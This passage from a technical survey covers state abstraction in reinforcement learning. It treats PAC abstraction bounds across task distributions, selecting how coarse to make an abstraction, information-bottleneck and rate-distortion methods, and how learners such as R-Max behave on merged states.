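Suppose a merging test guarantees a value loss of at most τ in a single task. Abel and colleagues limit the average loss of its PAC version over the distribution of tasks. With probability at least 1 − δ, the sampling was not misleading, and a merged pair then passes the test in at least a share 1 − 2δ of tasks. Multiplying the two gives at least 1 − 3δ. In those cases the loss is at most τ, and otherwise it is at most VMax = RMax/(1 − γ), the largest possible value. The expected loss is therefore at most

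(1 − 3δ)τ + 3δ·VMax.

A version with an extra factor of ε on the first term is also in print, but the argument does not produce that factor.

The second term usually dominates. With γ = 0.95 and δ = 0.1, it is 6 out of a possible 20, even if the test causes no loss within a single task. Reducing it to 0.5 requires δ = 0.0083, and if ε equals δ, the sampling rule then calls for about 79,000 solved tasks. Abel and colleagues note that the bound is loose and that losses in practice should be smaller.

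### From one pair to the whole grouping

The sampling rule covers one pair of states at a time, but building an abstraction requires a decision about every pair. To make all the estimates accurate at once, the agent can require the error probabilities of all N pairs to add up to at most δ, which gives m ≥ ln(2N/δ)/(2ε²).

| States | Pairs | Tasks needed with δ = ε = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 150 |
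| 6 | 15 | 286 |
| 40 | 780 | 483 |
| 200 | 19,900 | 645 |
| 1,000,000 | about 5 × 10¹¹ | 1,497 |

The 300 tasks of the original rule therefore cover all pairs only up to six states. Covering more states takes few extra tasks, because the number needed grows with the logarithm of the number of pairs.

Passing a test in 90 per cent of tasks is also not a transitive property, even if the test is transitive within each task, and more tasks do not solve this problem. Suppose there are ten equally likely tasks. States A and B share their buckets in all but the first, and B and C in all but the second, so A and C share theirs in only eight. The rule merges A with B and B with C but not A with C, which no grouping can do. The clustering procedure would put all three states in one group, even though A and C pass in only 80 per cent of tasks. Each further link in the chain can lower the pass rate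 by another 10 points, and the two ends of a chain of 11 states might never pass in the same task. The speed of the bucket test therefore does not carry over automatically to its PAC version.

Bucketing also becomes stricter when two states must share a bucket in many tasks. If Q* shifts from task to task, the states' positions within their buckets shift too. Two values 0.008 apart would then fall into different buckets of width 0.02 in about 40 per cent of tasks. For the states to share a bucket in 90 per cent of tasks, the gap must be below about d/10, while the loss bound still uses the full bucket width d.

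A third problem affects the expected-loss theorem itself. Its proof uses the probability that one merged pair passes the test, but the single-task bound τ holds only if all the groups pass in the same task. Suppose an agent must get through 20 rooms in a row. It enters each room by the left or right door with equal probability and must choose between two switches, one that opens the next room and one that ends the task. After the last room, the agent earns 1 at every step forever. There are 20 equally likely tasks, one for each room. In each task, the correct switch depends on the door in that task's room and is the same for both doors in every other room.

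The two states in each room have the same Q* in 19 of the 20 tasks, or 95 per cent, so the agent merges them. But every task has one room where the agent can only guess because the states are merged, and it loses half its reward. With γ = 0.99, the optimal value from the entrance is about 81 and the loss is about 40. The theorem, with τ = 0 and δ = 0.1, would limit the expected loss to 30. This bound holds when the failures occur in the same few tasks, but not when they are spread over many.

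A stricter rule avoids all of this by keeping states together only if every sampled task groups them. The code released with the two papers, *rl abstraction* (Abel, 2017), includes a function meant to apply this rule, although it samples only two tasks by default. With buckets, each task's test is transitive, so the combined rule is too.

It also supports a guarantee for the whole grouping. If m + 1 tasks come in random order, the last one breaks the grouping built from the others only if it separates two states that all the others keep together. Each task that does this adds at least one group, so if G groups remain after all m + 1 tasks, at most G − 1 of the tasks can do it. Any task is equally likely to come last, so the chance that a new task breaks the grouping is at most (E[G] − 1)/(m + 1). After 300 tasks, this bound is 3 per cent if the expected number of groups is 10, and the expected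 loss is then at most τ + 0.03·VMax. With 150 expected groups, the bound is about 50 per cent, which is little help.

Under the stricter rule, a single unusual task can prevent a good merge. If two states differ in only 1 per cent of tasks, a sample of 300 tasks has a 95 per cent chance of including at least one where they differ, and the rule then keeps them separate.

### Solving the sampled tasks

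All of these counts assume that the agent can solve each sampled task exactly, for every state and action, which Abel calls an "unrealistic oracle". Acting well takes much less, since an agent can ignore states it never needs to visit. Exact values are also hard to learn. Jong and Stone's run of Q-learning left two actions that are both worth 3 with values of 3.00 and 2.60, which any buckets narrower than 0.4 would separate.

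The agent also has to solve the sampled tasks without the abstraction, which reduces the saving. By the earlier count for Upworld, learning one task takes about 740,000 tries without merging and 60,000 with it. If every task is like this and the agent solves the first 300 without merging, it needs about 264 million tries over 1,000 tasks instead of 740 million, a saving of 64 per cent. An agent that will face fewer than 300 tasks saves nothing.

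The procedure also compares every pair of states, so it works only when an agent can list them all. Asadi, Abel and Littman (2020) extend the same idea to states with continuous values, such as positions and speeds, in *Learning State Abstractions for Transfer in Continuous Control*. Their algorithm learns a function that maps these states to a limited number of abstract states, which tabular Q-learning then uses on new control problems. They also prove a bound on the lost value.

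### Learning with the merged states

Abel (2019), in *A Theory of State Abstraction for Reinforcement Learning*, says a useful abstraction should make learning and planning efficient, preserve the quality of the solution, and be easy to construct. Abel counts the lifelong results as meeting the last two criteria, but whether one theory can cover all three "remains an open question". On efficient learning, the 2018 paper contains a proof that the R-Max algorithm can fail on merged states (covered in the section on learning while the states are merged) and some small experiments.

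In those experiments, each agent draws a task, learns for a number of episodes and then starts again on a new one. The PAC abstractions use δ = ε = 0.1 and come in three versions, which merge states based on equal Q*, Q* within a tolerance or Q* buckets. The learners are Q-learning and Delayed Q-learning, and the main learning curves average over 100 sampled tasks.

Colour Rooms is an 11 × 11 grid that walls divide into four rooms. The agent starts in the bottom left corner, and the goal is equally likely to be in the far corner of any of the other three rooms. Reaching it earns 1 and ends the episode. Every cell is also red, blue, green or yellow, and an extra action paints the whole grid a random colour. The colour multiplies the number of states by four but doesn't affect rewards or movement. Q-learning collected more reward with each of the three abstractions than without. The reward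 curves had similar slopes by the end of the 100 episodes, so the gain came from finding a good policy sooner. Delayed Q-learning also ended with a better policy when it used the bucket abstraction.

The tasks in Colour Rooms are unusually favourable to the method. There are only three, each with probability one third, so a pair of states that fails in any one task passes in at most 67 per cent of tasks and is not merged. Neither the chains of states nor the scattered failures described above can arise.

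The gains were largest on a version of Upworld with 30 columns and 11 rows, where the goal is in one of the cells of the top row. Every learner did much better with an abstraction than without one.

The third test removed the colours and the paint action from Four Rooms and enlarged the grid to 15 × 15. Delayed Q-learning ran for 250 episodes of 100 steps. The abstractions kept about 150 of roughly 200 states on average. Few cells play the same role for all three goals, so a PAC abstraction that merges cautiously can merge few states. Learning was essentially no faster with the abstractions, but they did no harm.

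By contrast, a hand-made abstraction with one state for each room ruined learning, because it forces the agent to follow the same policy throughout a room. A person might plan a route room by room, but this agent also has to find the doorways. From the bottom left corner, an agent that always moves right or always moves up follows a wall into the next corner. The doorways in the standard layout are partway along the walls, so the agent leaves the room only when random exploration takes it through one. The four groups of states fail every criterion in the section on what merged states must have in common.

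Abel and colleagues also timed value iteration with and without merging as they enlarged four kinds of task. Merging saved much time on Upworld and Colour Rooms and less on plain Four Rooms and random MDPs. The policies found with and without merging had the same value in every case. The timings are for planning in a known model, so they do not measure how much experience merging would save a learner.

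The workshop paper had reached a less favorable conclusion from similar experiments with Q-learning. Merging helped consistently only in Upworld, and it brought no improvement in Four Rooms. Abel and colleagues suggest two reasons. On most steps, the agent moves between states in the same group, so merging doesn't help it explore. When a reward arrives, the agent credits it to every state in the group, which makes it harder to tell which states led to the reward.

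The two papers' results are consistent if merging helps mainly when a task contains something irrelevant, as the colours are by design. Plain Four Rooms contains little that is irrelevant, and the 2017 paper improved learning there by adding options that carry the agent from one group of merged states to another. Options alone also helped in both Four Rooms and Taxi, but combining them with merged states beat every other learner.

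## Choosing how coarse to make the abstraction

In Four Rooms, one state for each room was too coarse, and the PAC abstractions merged too little to speed up learning. The best level of coarseness between these extremes depends on how much data the agent has. More data reduces the estimation error but not the approximation error, so an agent with more data does better with smaller groups of states.

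### One bound for both errors

Jiang, Kulesza and Singh (2015), in *Abstraction Selection in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, put this trade-off into a single bound. Their agent has a fixed dataset, in which each sample records a state, an action, a reward and the next state. It builds an abstract MDP from the averages in the data, solves that MDP as if it were exact, and follows the solution in the ground MDP. With probability at least 1 − δ, the value loss in every state is at most

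2/(1 − γ)² × (Appr + Estm).

With rewards between 0 and 1, the two errors are

Appr = ε_R + γε_T/(2(1 − γ)),

Estm = (1/(1 − γ)) × √(ln(2|S_φ||A|/δ)/(2m)).

Appr is the approximation error. ε_R is the largest difference between a ground state's reward and its group's average reward. ε_T is the largest sum of absolute differences between a ground state's probabilities of reaching each group and its group's average probabilities. The averages weight each ground state by its share of the data. Appr divided by 1 − γ is the bound in the original simulation lemma.

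Estm is the estimation error, |S_φ| is the number of groups, |A| is the number of actions, and m is the number of samples for the group-action pair with the fewest. Each sample's outcome is the reward plus the discounted value of the next state, and it lies between 0 and 1/(1 − γ). Hoeffding's inequality again limits the error in the average outcome, and the logarithm makes the limit hold for every group and action at once.

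The number of groups appears only inside the logarithm, but it also affects m, because a fixed dataset has fewer samples per group when there are more groups. Unlike R-Max's threshold, m does not have to grow in proportion to the number of possible next states. The proof requires accurate averages for only one value function, the optimal one in the exact abstract MDP, rather than accurate estimates of every transition probability.

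The proof first bounds the one-step errors. The factor 2/(1 − γ)² then arises the same way as in the bound for merging states with similar Q* values.

### A worked case

Suppose γ = 0.9, δ = 0.05, there are four actions, and the data are spread evenly over groups and actions. A designer can use 1,000 exact groups, or 10 groups with a reward error of 0.05 and a transition error of 0.02.

The 1,000 groups have no approximation error. With N samples in total, each of their 4,000 group-action pairs gets N/4,000 samples, so the estimation error is about 1,548/√N. The 10 groups have an approximation error of 0.05 + 0.9 × 0.02/0.2 = 0.14 and an estimation error of about 121/√N. The bounds are equal when 1,548/√N = 0.14 + 121/√N, which gives N ≈ 1.04 × 10⁸.

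| Samples | Bound with 1,000 exact groups | Bound with 10 rough groups |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁴ | 3,096 | 271 |
| 10⁶ | 310 | 52 |
| 10⁸ | 31.0 | 30.4 |
| 10⁹ | 9.8 | 28.8 |
| 10¹⁰ | 3.1 | 28.2 |

The largest possible value here is 1/(1 − γ) = 10, so no policy can lose more than 10. The two bounds cross at about 30, so neither guarantees anything at that point. The bound for the fine abstraction falls below 10 at about 960 million samples, and the bound for the coarse one never does.

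The designer therefore cannot tell from this comparison which policy is better with 10⁸ samples, because the policy with the lower upper limit can still have the larger loss. The limits are also loose. With unlimited data, the simulation lemma from the section on lost reward caps the loss of the coarse abstraction at 2.8, a tenth of the 28 in this bound. Jiang and colleagues note that an earlier bound already lacked the extra factor of 1/(1 − γ), but it assumed a sufficiently large dataset.

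The comparison is more useful for showing how the choice depends on the problem. Halving the coarse abstraction's errors quadruples the data needed to justify the fine one, because estimation error shrinks only with the square root of N. Doubling the number of fine groups slightly more than doubles the data needed. The factor 2/(1 − γ)² multiplies both bounds, so a sharper proof that reduced it would not change the amount of data at which they cross.

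### Testing whether the data justify more groups

A designer rarely knows ε_R and ε_T. Estimating them directly would require an accurate model of the ground MDP, and states are merged because there is too little data to learn one. Jiang and colleagues instead compare two abstractions with each other. They assume that the two are nested, meaning that the fine abstraction only splits groups of the coarse one. This holds when the fine abstraction uses all of the coarse one's state variables and some others.

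Their procedure has four steps:

1. Build the coarse model from the data, solve it, and give each ground state the Q-values of its coarse group.
2. For each fine group and action, average the reward plus γ times the highest of these Q-values in the next state, over all the samples of that group and action.
3. Find the largest difference between these averages and the Q-values from step 1.
4. Choose the fine abstraction if this difference is at least twice the estimation error of the fine abstraction, calculated with δ/3 in place of δ. Otherwise choose the coarse one.

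Steps 2 and 3 check whether the coarse solution satisfies the Bellman equation of the fine model. If it does, the two models have the same Q*, so the extra groups are unnecessary. The threshold allows for differences due only to sampling.

The machine example from the first section shows how the test works. Merging the worn and repaired states with equal weights gives Q-values of 7.5 for running and 7.25 for repairing. In the fine model, repairing the worn machine is worth 0 + 0.9 × 7.5 = 6.75 after one update, which is 0.5 below the merged value. No other difference is larger. With γ = 0.9 and δ = 0.05, the threshold falls to 0.5 after about 4,900 samples of each action in each state. Until then, the test will usually keep the states merged, and while they are merged the operator never repairs the worn machine.

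The fine model would find the right policy much sooner. Repairing is the better choice whenever its success rate is above 0.11. The true rate is 0.8, so ten samples of each state-action pair would almost always be enough to identify the better choice. The sample threshold is high because it must hold for the worst possible rewards and transitions.

The guarantee covers both outcomes of the test. With probability at least 1 − δ, the loss of the selected abstraction is at most 2/(1 − γ)² times the smaller of

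Appr(fine) + ((3 − γ)/(1 − γ)) Estm(fine) and

((3 − γ)/(1 − γ)) Appr(coarse) + ((1 + γ)/(1 − γ)) Estm(coarse),

where both estimation errors use δ/3. The result is close to the bound that the designer would get by knowing the better abstraction in advance, but with multipliers of up to 21 when γ = 0.9. In the worked case, this makes the guarantee informative only after about 5 × 10¹¹ samples.

If the fine abstraction is exact, the difference in step 3 measures the error of the coarse one. If both are approximate, the designer would need the gap between their errors, and Jiang and colleagues prove that the distance between the two models is a good enough substitute. Each fine group lies inside one coarse group, and its value is an average over its ground states, so the fine model cannot be much further from the ground model than the coarse one is. For any value function, the distance from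 the ground model to the fine model plus the distance from the fine model to the coarse model is at most three times the distance from the ground model to the coarse model.

With more than two nested candidates, the procedure starts with the coarsest and compares the current choice with each finer candidate in turn. The proof requires this order. The guarantee also requires independent samples from a fixed distribution that covers every state and action. One long run of an agent does not produce such samples, even if its policy never changes.

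Jiang and colleagues compare their test with several alternatives. Assaf Hallak, Dotan Di-Castro and Shie Mannor proposed a similar test for nested candidates in 2013, but proved only that it finds an exact abstraction, if there is one, as the amount of data grows without limit. Another option is to set some data aside to estimate how well each abstraction's policy performs. If a random policy collected those data, the usual unbiased estimate can use only the runs in which every action matches the policy under test. With four actions and ten steps, that is about one run in a million. Estimating performance with a model built from the data would use every run, but this requires an accurate model of the ground MDP, which the designer lacks.

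### Selecting from a library while acting

In 2014, Ronald Ortner, Odalric-Ambrym Maillard and Daniil Ryabko studied how an agent can choose an abstraction while it acts and learns. According to Jiang and colleagues, the 2014 algorithm tests whether each abstraction in a set of candidates correctly predicts the reward the agent then collects. The candidates need not be nested. The bound on the reward forgone while learning depends on the total number of abstract states across all the candidates.

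In the worked case, that total is 1,010, so the limit is no better than for an agent that always used the 1,000 groups. The approach is more attractive when the candidates are unrelated. Five candidates with 100 groups each have a total of 500, while a single abstraction that keeps all their distinctions could have up to 100⁵ groups. Jiang and colleagues' bound depends only on the better candidate, but it doesn't help when the candidates are unrelated. In the online setting, the agent also has to collect its own data, which adds the problems covered in the next section.

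Research on online selection often measures reward per step without discounting. The time needed to move around the MDP then replaces the effective horizon 1/(1 − γ). In *Markov Chain Estimation, Approximation, and Aggregation for Average Reward Markov Decision Processes*, Ortner (2025) shows that planning with an approximate model loses at most 2ε_R + Dε_T per step under mild conditions. D is the diameter, the longest expected time to get from one state to another under the fastest policy for that pair. With the errors of the 10 rough groups and a diameter of 10, the loss is at most 0.3 per step, compared with 0.28 per step for the discounted bound of 2.8 in the worked case.

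### A price on abstract states

A designer can also set the level by deciding how much reward an extra abstract state must bring. Abel, Arumugam and colleagues (2019), in *State Abstraction as Compression in Apprenticeship Learning*, consider an agent that watches an expert and tries to perform as well with as few abstract states as possible. They minimise

|S_φ| + β × (expected loss),

where the loss is the expert's value minus the value of the abstract policy, averaged over the states that the expert visits. States that the expert reaches later count for less. An extra abstract state is worthwhile if it reduces the expected loss by more than 1/β, so a larger β produces a finer abstraction.

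In the version of Upworld with a single rewarding cell, the expert steps right once, climbs the second column and stays at the top. An agent with one abstract state could always move up, which matches the expert everywhere the expert goes except in the starting cell. There the agent loses the full value of 12.6, but that cell has a weight of only 1 − γ = 0.05 in the average, so the expected loss is 0.63. Giving the starting cell its own abstract state removes the loss, but the objective favours this only if β is at least 1.6. With a smaller β, the agent keeps moving up everywhere and earns nothing from the starting cell.

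### Solving it with the information bottleneck

Abel and colleagues know of no efficient way to minimise this objective, so they replace both terms. The replacement comes from rate-distortion theory, the branch of information theory that studies how much a signal can shrink before the errors in the reconstruction become too large. The information bottleneck, which Naftali Tishby, Fernando Pereira and William Bialek introduced in 1999, is a version in which the compressed signal has to predict some other quantity. Here the signal is the state, and the quantity to predict is the expert's action. The new objective is

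H(S_φ) + β × E[D_KL(π_E(· | s) ‖ π_φ(· | φ(s)))].

H(S_φ) is the entropy of the abstract state, roughly the average number of bits needed to record which group the expert is in. D_KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the expert and the abstract policy choose each action with the same probability and grows as their probabilities differ more.

The algorithm starts with a random grouping and repeats three steps until little changes:

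1. Assign each state s to the group with the highest value of log(the group's share of visits) − β × (the divergence between the expert's choices in s and the group's policy).
2. Recompute each group's share of the expert's visits.
3. Set each group's policy to the average of the expert's choices in its states, weighted by visits.

The first term in step 1 draws states towards groups that are already large, and the second draws them towards groups with a similar policy. The process ends at a local minimum, which may not be the best grouping. The expert must have some chance of taking every action in every state, because otherwise the divergence can be infinite.

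Two results are meant to connect the new objective to the original one, but neither holds exactly as stated. The first limits the number of groups that receive more than a share δ_min of visits to H/(δ_min log₂(1/δ_min)), where H is the entropy of the distribution of visits over groups. This fails when one group receives every visit, because H is then 0 and the limit is zero groups. Adding 1 corrects the limit for any δ_min up to a quarter. The corrected limit is still loose, since it is about 31 groups when the expert uses only four groups, equally often, and δ_min is 0.01.

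The second result bounds the expected loss by √(2k)/(1 − γ), where k is the average divergence, but this bound can fail. Suppose an expert earns 1 per step by always taking the same action, and a single wrong action ends all reward. With γ = 0.99, the expert's value is 100. A copy that makes a mistake on 1 per cent of steps has a divergence of 0.01 and a value of about 50, so it loses about 50, while the bound is only 14. The proof counts the effect of acting differently now but omits the effect of doing so later. Multiplying the bound by another 1/(1 − γ) makes it valid for the loss from the starting state, though much weaker.

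### Results in a grid world and in Breakout

The method works well on Four Rooms. Abel and colleagues used an 11 × 11 grid with a reward of 1 for reaching the top right corner and a discount factor of 0.99. Moves go in the intended direction with probability 0.9. The expert follows the optimal policy but takes a random action 5 per cent of the time. They ran the method 500 times with values of β between 0 and 4.

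With β = 0, the algorithm merged all states into one, and the policy's value was about 0.45 below the expert's. At β = 1, it found four groups, roughly one for each direction of movement, and the policy matched the expert. It found five groups at β = 2 and nine at β = 20, with no further gain in value. Two groups were nearly enough to match the expert when the policy could randomize its choice of actions. A version that assigns states to groups by probability barely improved until β reached 1, perhaps because it has many more possible solutions to search.

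These values measure how well a policy on the groups can perform, not how easily an agent can learn it. A later test ran Q-learning on the groups, with β ranging from 0.01 to 100. Over 100 episodes, the agent did better with the groups from β = 1 than with coarser or finer ones. Over 1,000 episodes, Q-learning without merging eventually overtook every version with merged states. The best level of abstraction thus became finer as the data grew, as one would expect from the approximation and estimation errors.

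Abel and colleagues also applied the idea to Breakout, an Atari game in which the player bounces a ball off a paddle to break bricks. The expert was a neural network that had learned the game by reinforcement learning. A second network compressed four consecutive screens into 25 numbers and predicted the expert's action from them, with β again setting the trade-off between compressing the state and matching the expert. The reward moved closer to the expert's as β increased, but levelled off below it. Abel and colleagues suspect that 25 numbers are too few. Images reconstructed from the compressed state showed the paddle's position and the shape of the bricks at β = 2,048, and much less at β = 2.

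The method needs an expert and keeps only the information necessary to imitate that expert. The main objection in *Learning Discrete State Abstractions With Deep Variational Inference*, which tested approximate bisimulation on Column World, is that the resulting abstract MDP can represent the policies it was learned from but cannot support planning for a new task. That paper's method uses the same kind of bottleneck but predicts learned Q-values instead of the expert's actions.

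### Refining the abstraction during planning

Rosas uses rate-distortion theory without an expert and compresses actions along with states. The abstraction is "soft", which means that each state, and each action in a state, belongs to abstract ones with certain probabilities. Actions can have different names in different states, as in the homomorphisms described earlier. The method minimises

I(S̄; S) + λ I(Ā; S, A | S̄) + β × (average distortion).

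The first term is the number of bits that the abstract state S̄ carries about the ground state S. The second is the number of additional bits that the abstract action Ā carries about the state and action. The distortion is a bisimulation-style distance between each state-action pair and the pair that represents it after compression. Raising β gives a finer abstraction, and raising λ penalizes information about actions more heavily.

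The method also changes β as planning proceeds. Rosas proves that the error in the value estimates is at most

(learning error + abstraction error)/(1 − γ).

The agent starts with a coarse abstraction and moves to a finer one when the learning error falls to the size of the abstraction error. The learning error is how much the current abstract values still change in one Bellman update. The abstraction error is the largest expected distance between a state and its representatives.

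Suppose the abstraction error is 0.14, the learning error starts at 1, and γ = 0.9. The bound starts at 11.4. Each round of value iteration multiplies the learning error by at most 0.9, so within 19 rounds the learning error falls to 0.14 and the bound to 2.8. Further planning on the same abstraction could at most halve the bound, to 1.4, so refining the abstraction is a better use of effort.

Rosas tested the method on three tasks in which the planner knows the model. DoorKey is a grid in which the agent must pick up a key to open a door on the way to the goal. The table gives the effective number of state-action pairs, as a fraction of the original number, at the first point where the policy was optimal. The effective number is 2 raised to the number of bits the abstraction keeps, not a count of groups.

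| Task | Exact bisimulation | Exact homomorphism | Adaptive method | States kept | Actions kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four Rooms | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.32 | 0.37 | 0.86 |
| Taxi | 1.00 | 0.33 | 0.16 | 0.67 | 0.24 |
| DoorKey | 1.00 | 0.20 | 0.13 | 0.37 | 0.36 |

Bisimulation merged nothing in any of the three tasks. The adaptive method's total is the product of the last two columns, which show where each task can be compressed. In Taxi, picking up and dropping off a passenger matter in only a few places, so most of the saving comes from compressing the actions. The method settled at an intermediate level of abstraction in Four Rooms and DoorKey, while Taxi needed a relatively fine one before performance improved.

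In a fourth task, SysAdmin, the agent looks after a ring of N machines, which fail more often when their neighbours are down, and can reboot one at a time. The ring has 2^N states. As N grew, the abstraction needed for 99 per cent of the full reward kept a smaller and smaller fraction of the information about states and actions. It mostly kept information about local patterns of failure and the number of machines down.

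The method shrinks the representation but does not save computing time or experience. It first needs a distance between state-action pairs, which takes a lot of computation to find exactly. Its learning error comes from unfinished planning, unlike Jiang and colleagues' estimation error, which comes from limited data. Rosas suggests estimating both terms from samples as the next step. The refinement rule uses the average distortion, while the proof uses the worst case, so the bound does not directly cover every switch the method makes.

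### Fewer abstract states for larger problems

In Jiang and colleagues' bound, enough data always justifies a finer abstraction if it is more accurate. This can fail when the agent must apply what it learned to a larger version of the task, because extra data from small problems may never include the abstract states that large ones require. Mustakim and Lehnert (2026) analyse this case in *Smaller Abstract State Spaces Enable Cross-Scale Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*.

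In this setting, the agent does not see the state and knows only its history of observations and actions, so the abstraction merges histories. Training and test tasks have the same transitions, rewards and observations and differ only in where the agent starts, but a test task may start so far from the goal that the agent never visits the training states.

Mustakim and Lehnert bound the loss in the test task by adding up four errors. Two of them measure how badly the merge distorts rewards and transitions, and the other two measure how much the abstract MDP in training differs from the one in the test. Writing the reward errors as e_r and u_r and the transition errors as e_p and u_p, the loss is at most

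(1/(1 − γ)) × the sum of [e_r + γe_p/(2(1 − γ)) + u_r + γu_p/(2(1 − γ))] over two policies,

the optimal one and the one the agent learned. Each error is an average over the states and actions that the policy visits in the test, not a worst case over all of them. A large error in a rarely visited place therefore adds little to the bound. For example, in a long corridor where the agent must always move left, one abstract state can stand for every position before the goal. The model is badly wrong only at the last step. The disadvantage is that the designer cannot check the condition in advance, because it depends on a policy that the agent has not yet learned.

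A corollary links the loss to the number of abstract states, n. After T training steps, the loss is at most of the order of

1/n^|A| + (1 − (n − 1)/(T + n − 1)) ε + (n − 1)/(T + n − 1) + B.

The first term is the approximation error, which falls as n grows. The second is the error ε of the learned model on abstract states that the agent has visited. The third accounts for abstract states it has not visited. B covers differences between the training and test tasks that more training cannot remove. With T = 1,000, the third term is 0.009 for 10 abstract states and 0.5 for 1,000. The sum therefore falls at first and then rises as n increases.

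This result depends on strong assumptions. The agent's model must be accurate to within ε wherever it has been, and its predictions elsewhere may be arbitrary. The training visits and the test visits are each divided among the abstract states in proportions drawn uniformly from all possible divisions. If the two divisions are drawn independently, the third term equals the expected share of test visits that fall on abstract states missing from T independent training visits. In a real pair of tasks, the two divisions are usually related, so the term could be much smaller or larger. The first term also cannot hold for every abstraction, since splitting states by an irrelevant colour raises n without making the model more accurate.

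Two examples show the effect without relying on the corollary. In the first, an agent on an infinite grid searches for a goal and learns after each move only whether it got closer or farther away. Its abstract state is the last k moves and observations. For every k, Mustakim and Lehnert listed all the histories that can arise from starting points within three steps of the goal and counted which action was best for each. They tested the resulting policy from 50 steps away. Because the list is complete, the results don't include errors from limited training.

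The policy made many mistakes with one or two remembered steps, the fewest with four, and more again with longer memories. Each extra step multiplies the number of possible memories by up to eight (four moves times two observations), so the agent more often met memories that never occur near the goal and had to choose at random. It still made few mistakes when it recognised a longer memory. The agent needs to know only which of eight directions to go in, and four remembered steps are enough to work that out.

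In the second example, a sign at the start tells the agent to go left or right along a corridor, and the agent sees nothing else until it reaches the goal. Three abstract states are enough, one for each sign and one for the goal. An agent that uses them solves corridors of any length after training on short ones. An agent that treats every history as a separate state quickly drops to chance performance as the corridors get longer, because it has never seen histories that long.

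The training tasks must still cover every abstract state. If the agent sees only one of the two signs in training, it cannot respond to the other, no matter how few states it has. Mustakim and Lehnert choose the abstraction themselves in both examples and leave open how an agent could learn one.

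## Learning while the states are merged

Once the states are grouped, a planner can build the abstract MDP with fixed weights and solve it, or a learner can act in the ground MDP while seeing only the group φ(s) of its current state s. Most of the bounds on lost reward so far cover the planner. A reinforcement learner usually has no model from which to build an abstract MDP, so it has to learn from experience in which it sees only φ(s).

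The machine from the first section shows how far the two can differ. With equal weights, the planner's policy always runs the machine, which earns a total of 5 from the worn state. A learner that tries both actions repairs the machine by accident, usually at the first attempt, and then earns 1 at every step whichever action it takes.

Abel states as a corollary that, for any learning algorithm that updates its policy, there is some MDP and some merge for which acting in the ground MDP through φ gives a different expected sequence of states than acting in the abstract MDP with equal weights. The abstract MDP's weights stay fixed, while the mix of ground states in each group changes whenever the agent's policy does. Under bisimulation the two processes agree, because the weights do not affect the abstract MDP.

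### A chain of three states

Learning through φ helped with the machine, but it can also fail completely. Abel first published the standard example with three co-authors in 2018. It has three states in a row, and the agent starts in the first. Left and right move the agent one state along, or leave it in place at an end of the row, and loop always leaves it in place. Looping in the third state, the goal, earns 1. Looping in either of the others earns 0.001, and no other action earns anything. With γ = 0.95, the Q* values are:

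| State | Left | Right | Loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 17.15 | 18.05 | 17.15 |
| Second | 17.15 | 19.00 | 18.05 |
| Goal | 18.05 | 19.00 | 20.00 |

Abel scales these values so that the largest is 1 and sets the tolerance to 0.1. In the table's units, the tolerance is 2 and the values of the first two states differ by at most 0.95, so the states can merge.

R-Max gives every under-explored pair the same highest value, so at first all three actions tie. Abel's version breaks ties in rotation:

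| Step | Action | Move | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Left | First to first | 0 |
| 2 | Right | First to second | 0 |
| 3 | Loop | Second to second | 0.001 |
| 4 | Left | Second to first | 0 |
| 5 | Right | First to second | 0 |
| 6 | Loop | Second to second | 0.001 |

Steps 4 to 6 then repeat until each action has its m tries. Every try of *right* started in the first state and ended in the second, which belongs to the same group. In the learned model, no action leaves the group, and looping gives the highest reward. The agent therefore loops in the second state forever, getting a value of 0.02 when 19 was possible.

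Going right in both merged states and looping at the goal is an optimal policy. A planner that weights the two states equally finds it, because going right then leaves the group half the time and is worth 18.10, while looping once first is worth 17.19. R-Max fails because its data on going right put all the weight on the first state, not because of how the states are grouped.

Abel uses this chain to prove that R-Max with ties broken in rotation is no longer guaranteed to be PAC-MDP when it is combined with an abstraction whose value loss is bounded. This holds even if a step counts as a mistake only when it loses more than the abstraction itself allows. In the chain, every step after the exploration phase is such a mistake, so the number of mistakes has no limit. Making the reward of 0.001 smaller makes each mistake worse.

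Abel ran R-Max and Delayed Q-learning on the chain for 250 steps, with and without the merge, and averaged the results over 50 runs. R-Max with merged states did not get close to a good policy. Abel left open whether Delayed Q-learning keeps its PAC-MDP guarantee on merged states.

The failure depends on R-Max trying the three actions in a fixed rotation. Any order produces it, because exactly one left comes between any two rights. If R-Max broke ties at random, it would reach the goal after nine steps on average. A single try of right from the second state would also change the outcome if m is below about 19,000, because even the small chance of reaching the goal that R-Max would then estimate is worth more than looping. Breaking ties at random fixes the problem in this chain but gives no general guarantee, because R-Max stops counting after m tries and the mix of states that supplied those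 tries stays in its model permanently.

### When counting transitions still works

A learner that counts transitions can keep a guarantee if merged states have similar rewards and similar probabilities of entering each group. Starre, Loog and colleagues (2022) prove this for R-Max in *An Analysis of Model-Based Reinforcement Learning From Abstracted Observations*, an expanded version of the paper that contains the example with groups A, B and C. The three-state chain does not meet their condition, because the action right always keeps the agent in the group from the first state and always takes it out from the second.

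The usual proofs fail because the outcomes that an agent records for a merged group depend on one another and also have different distributions, since they come from different ground states. Either problem can be handled alone. Starre and colleagues extend the standard bound to independent outcomes with different distributions. Alexander Strehl and Michael Littman had already shown that this bound covers the dependence that arises without merging, but their argument needs every outcome to have the same distribution.

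The new proof has three steps.

1. **Choose a target that moves with the data.** Take the ground states in which the agent tried action a while it was in group g, and weight each one by its share of those tries. The target is the abstract model with these weights. The agent cannot compute it, because it does not see the ground states, but the proof needs only that it exists.

2. **Compare each outcome with its own ground state.** Suppose try i started in ground state X_i and ended in group Y_i. Give each group g′ a value z(g′) of +1 or −1, and let

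   Z_i = z(Y_i) − Σ_g′ T(g′ | X_i, a) z(g′).

Given everything that happened up to X_i, the expected value of Z_i is zero, whatever policy brought the agent there. A sequence with this property is a martingale difference sequence.

3. **Bound the average.** The Azuma–Hoeffding inequality does for such sequences what Hoeffding's inequality does for independent samples. Each Z_i is at most 2 in size, so the average of m of them exceeds ε with probability at most e^(−mε²/8). The total absolute difference between the counted model and the target is the largest such average over all 2^n ways of choosing the signs for n groups. It therefore exceeds ε with probability at most 2^n e^(−mε²/8).

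The model estimated from counts is therefore close to the abstract MDP for some set of weights. The bounds on lost reward for merging states with similar rewards and transitions hold for any weights, so they hold for this set.

For R-Max, the result is a number of steps that grows polynomially with the number of groups instead of the number of ground states. The price is an extra loss of up to 3g, where

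g = Tη_R + (T(T − 1)/2) η_T n.

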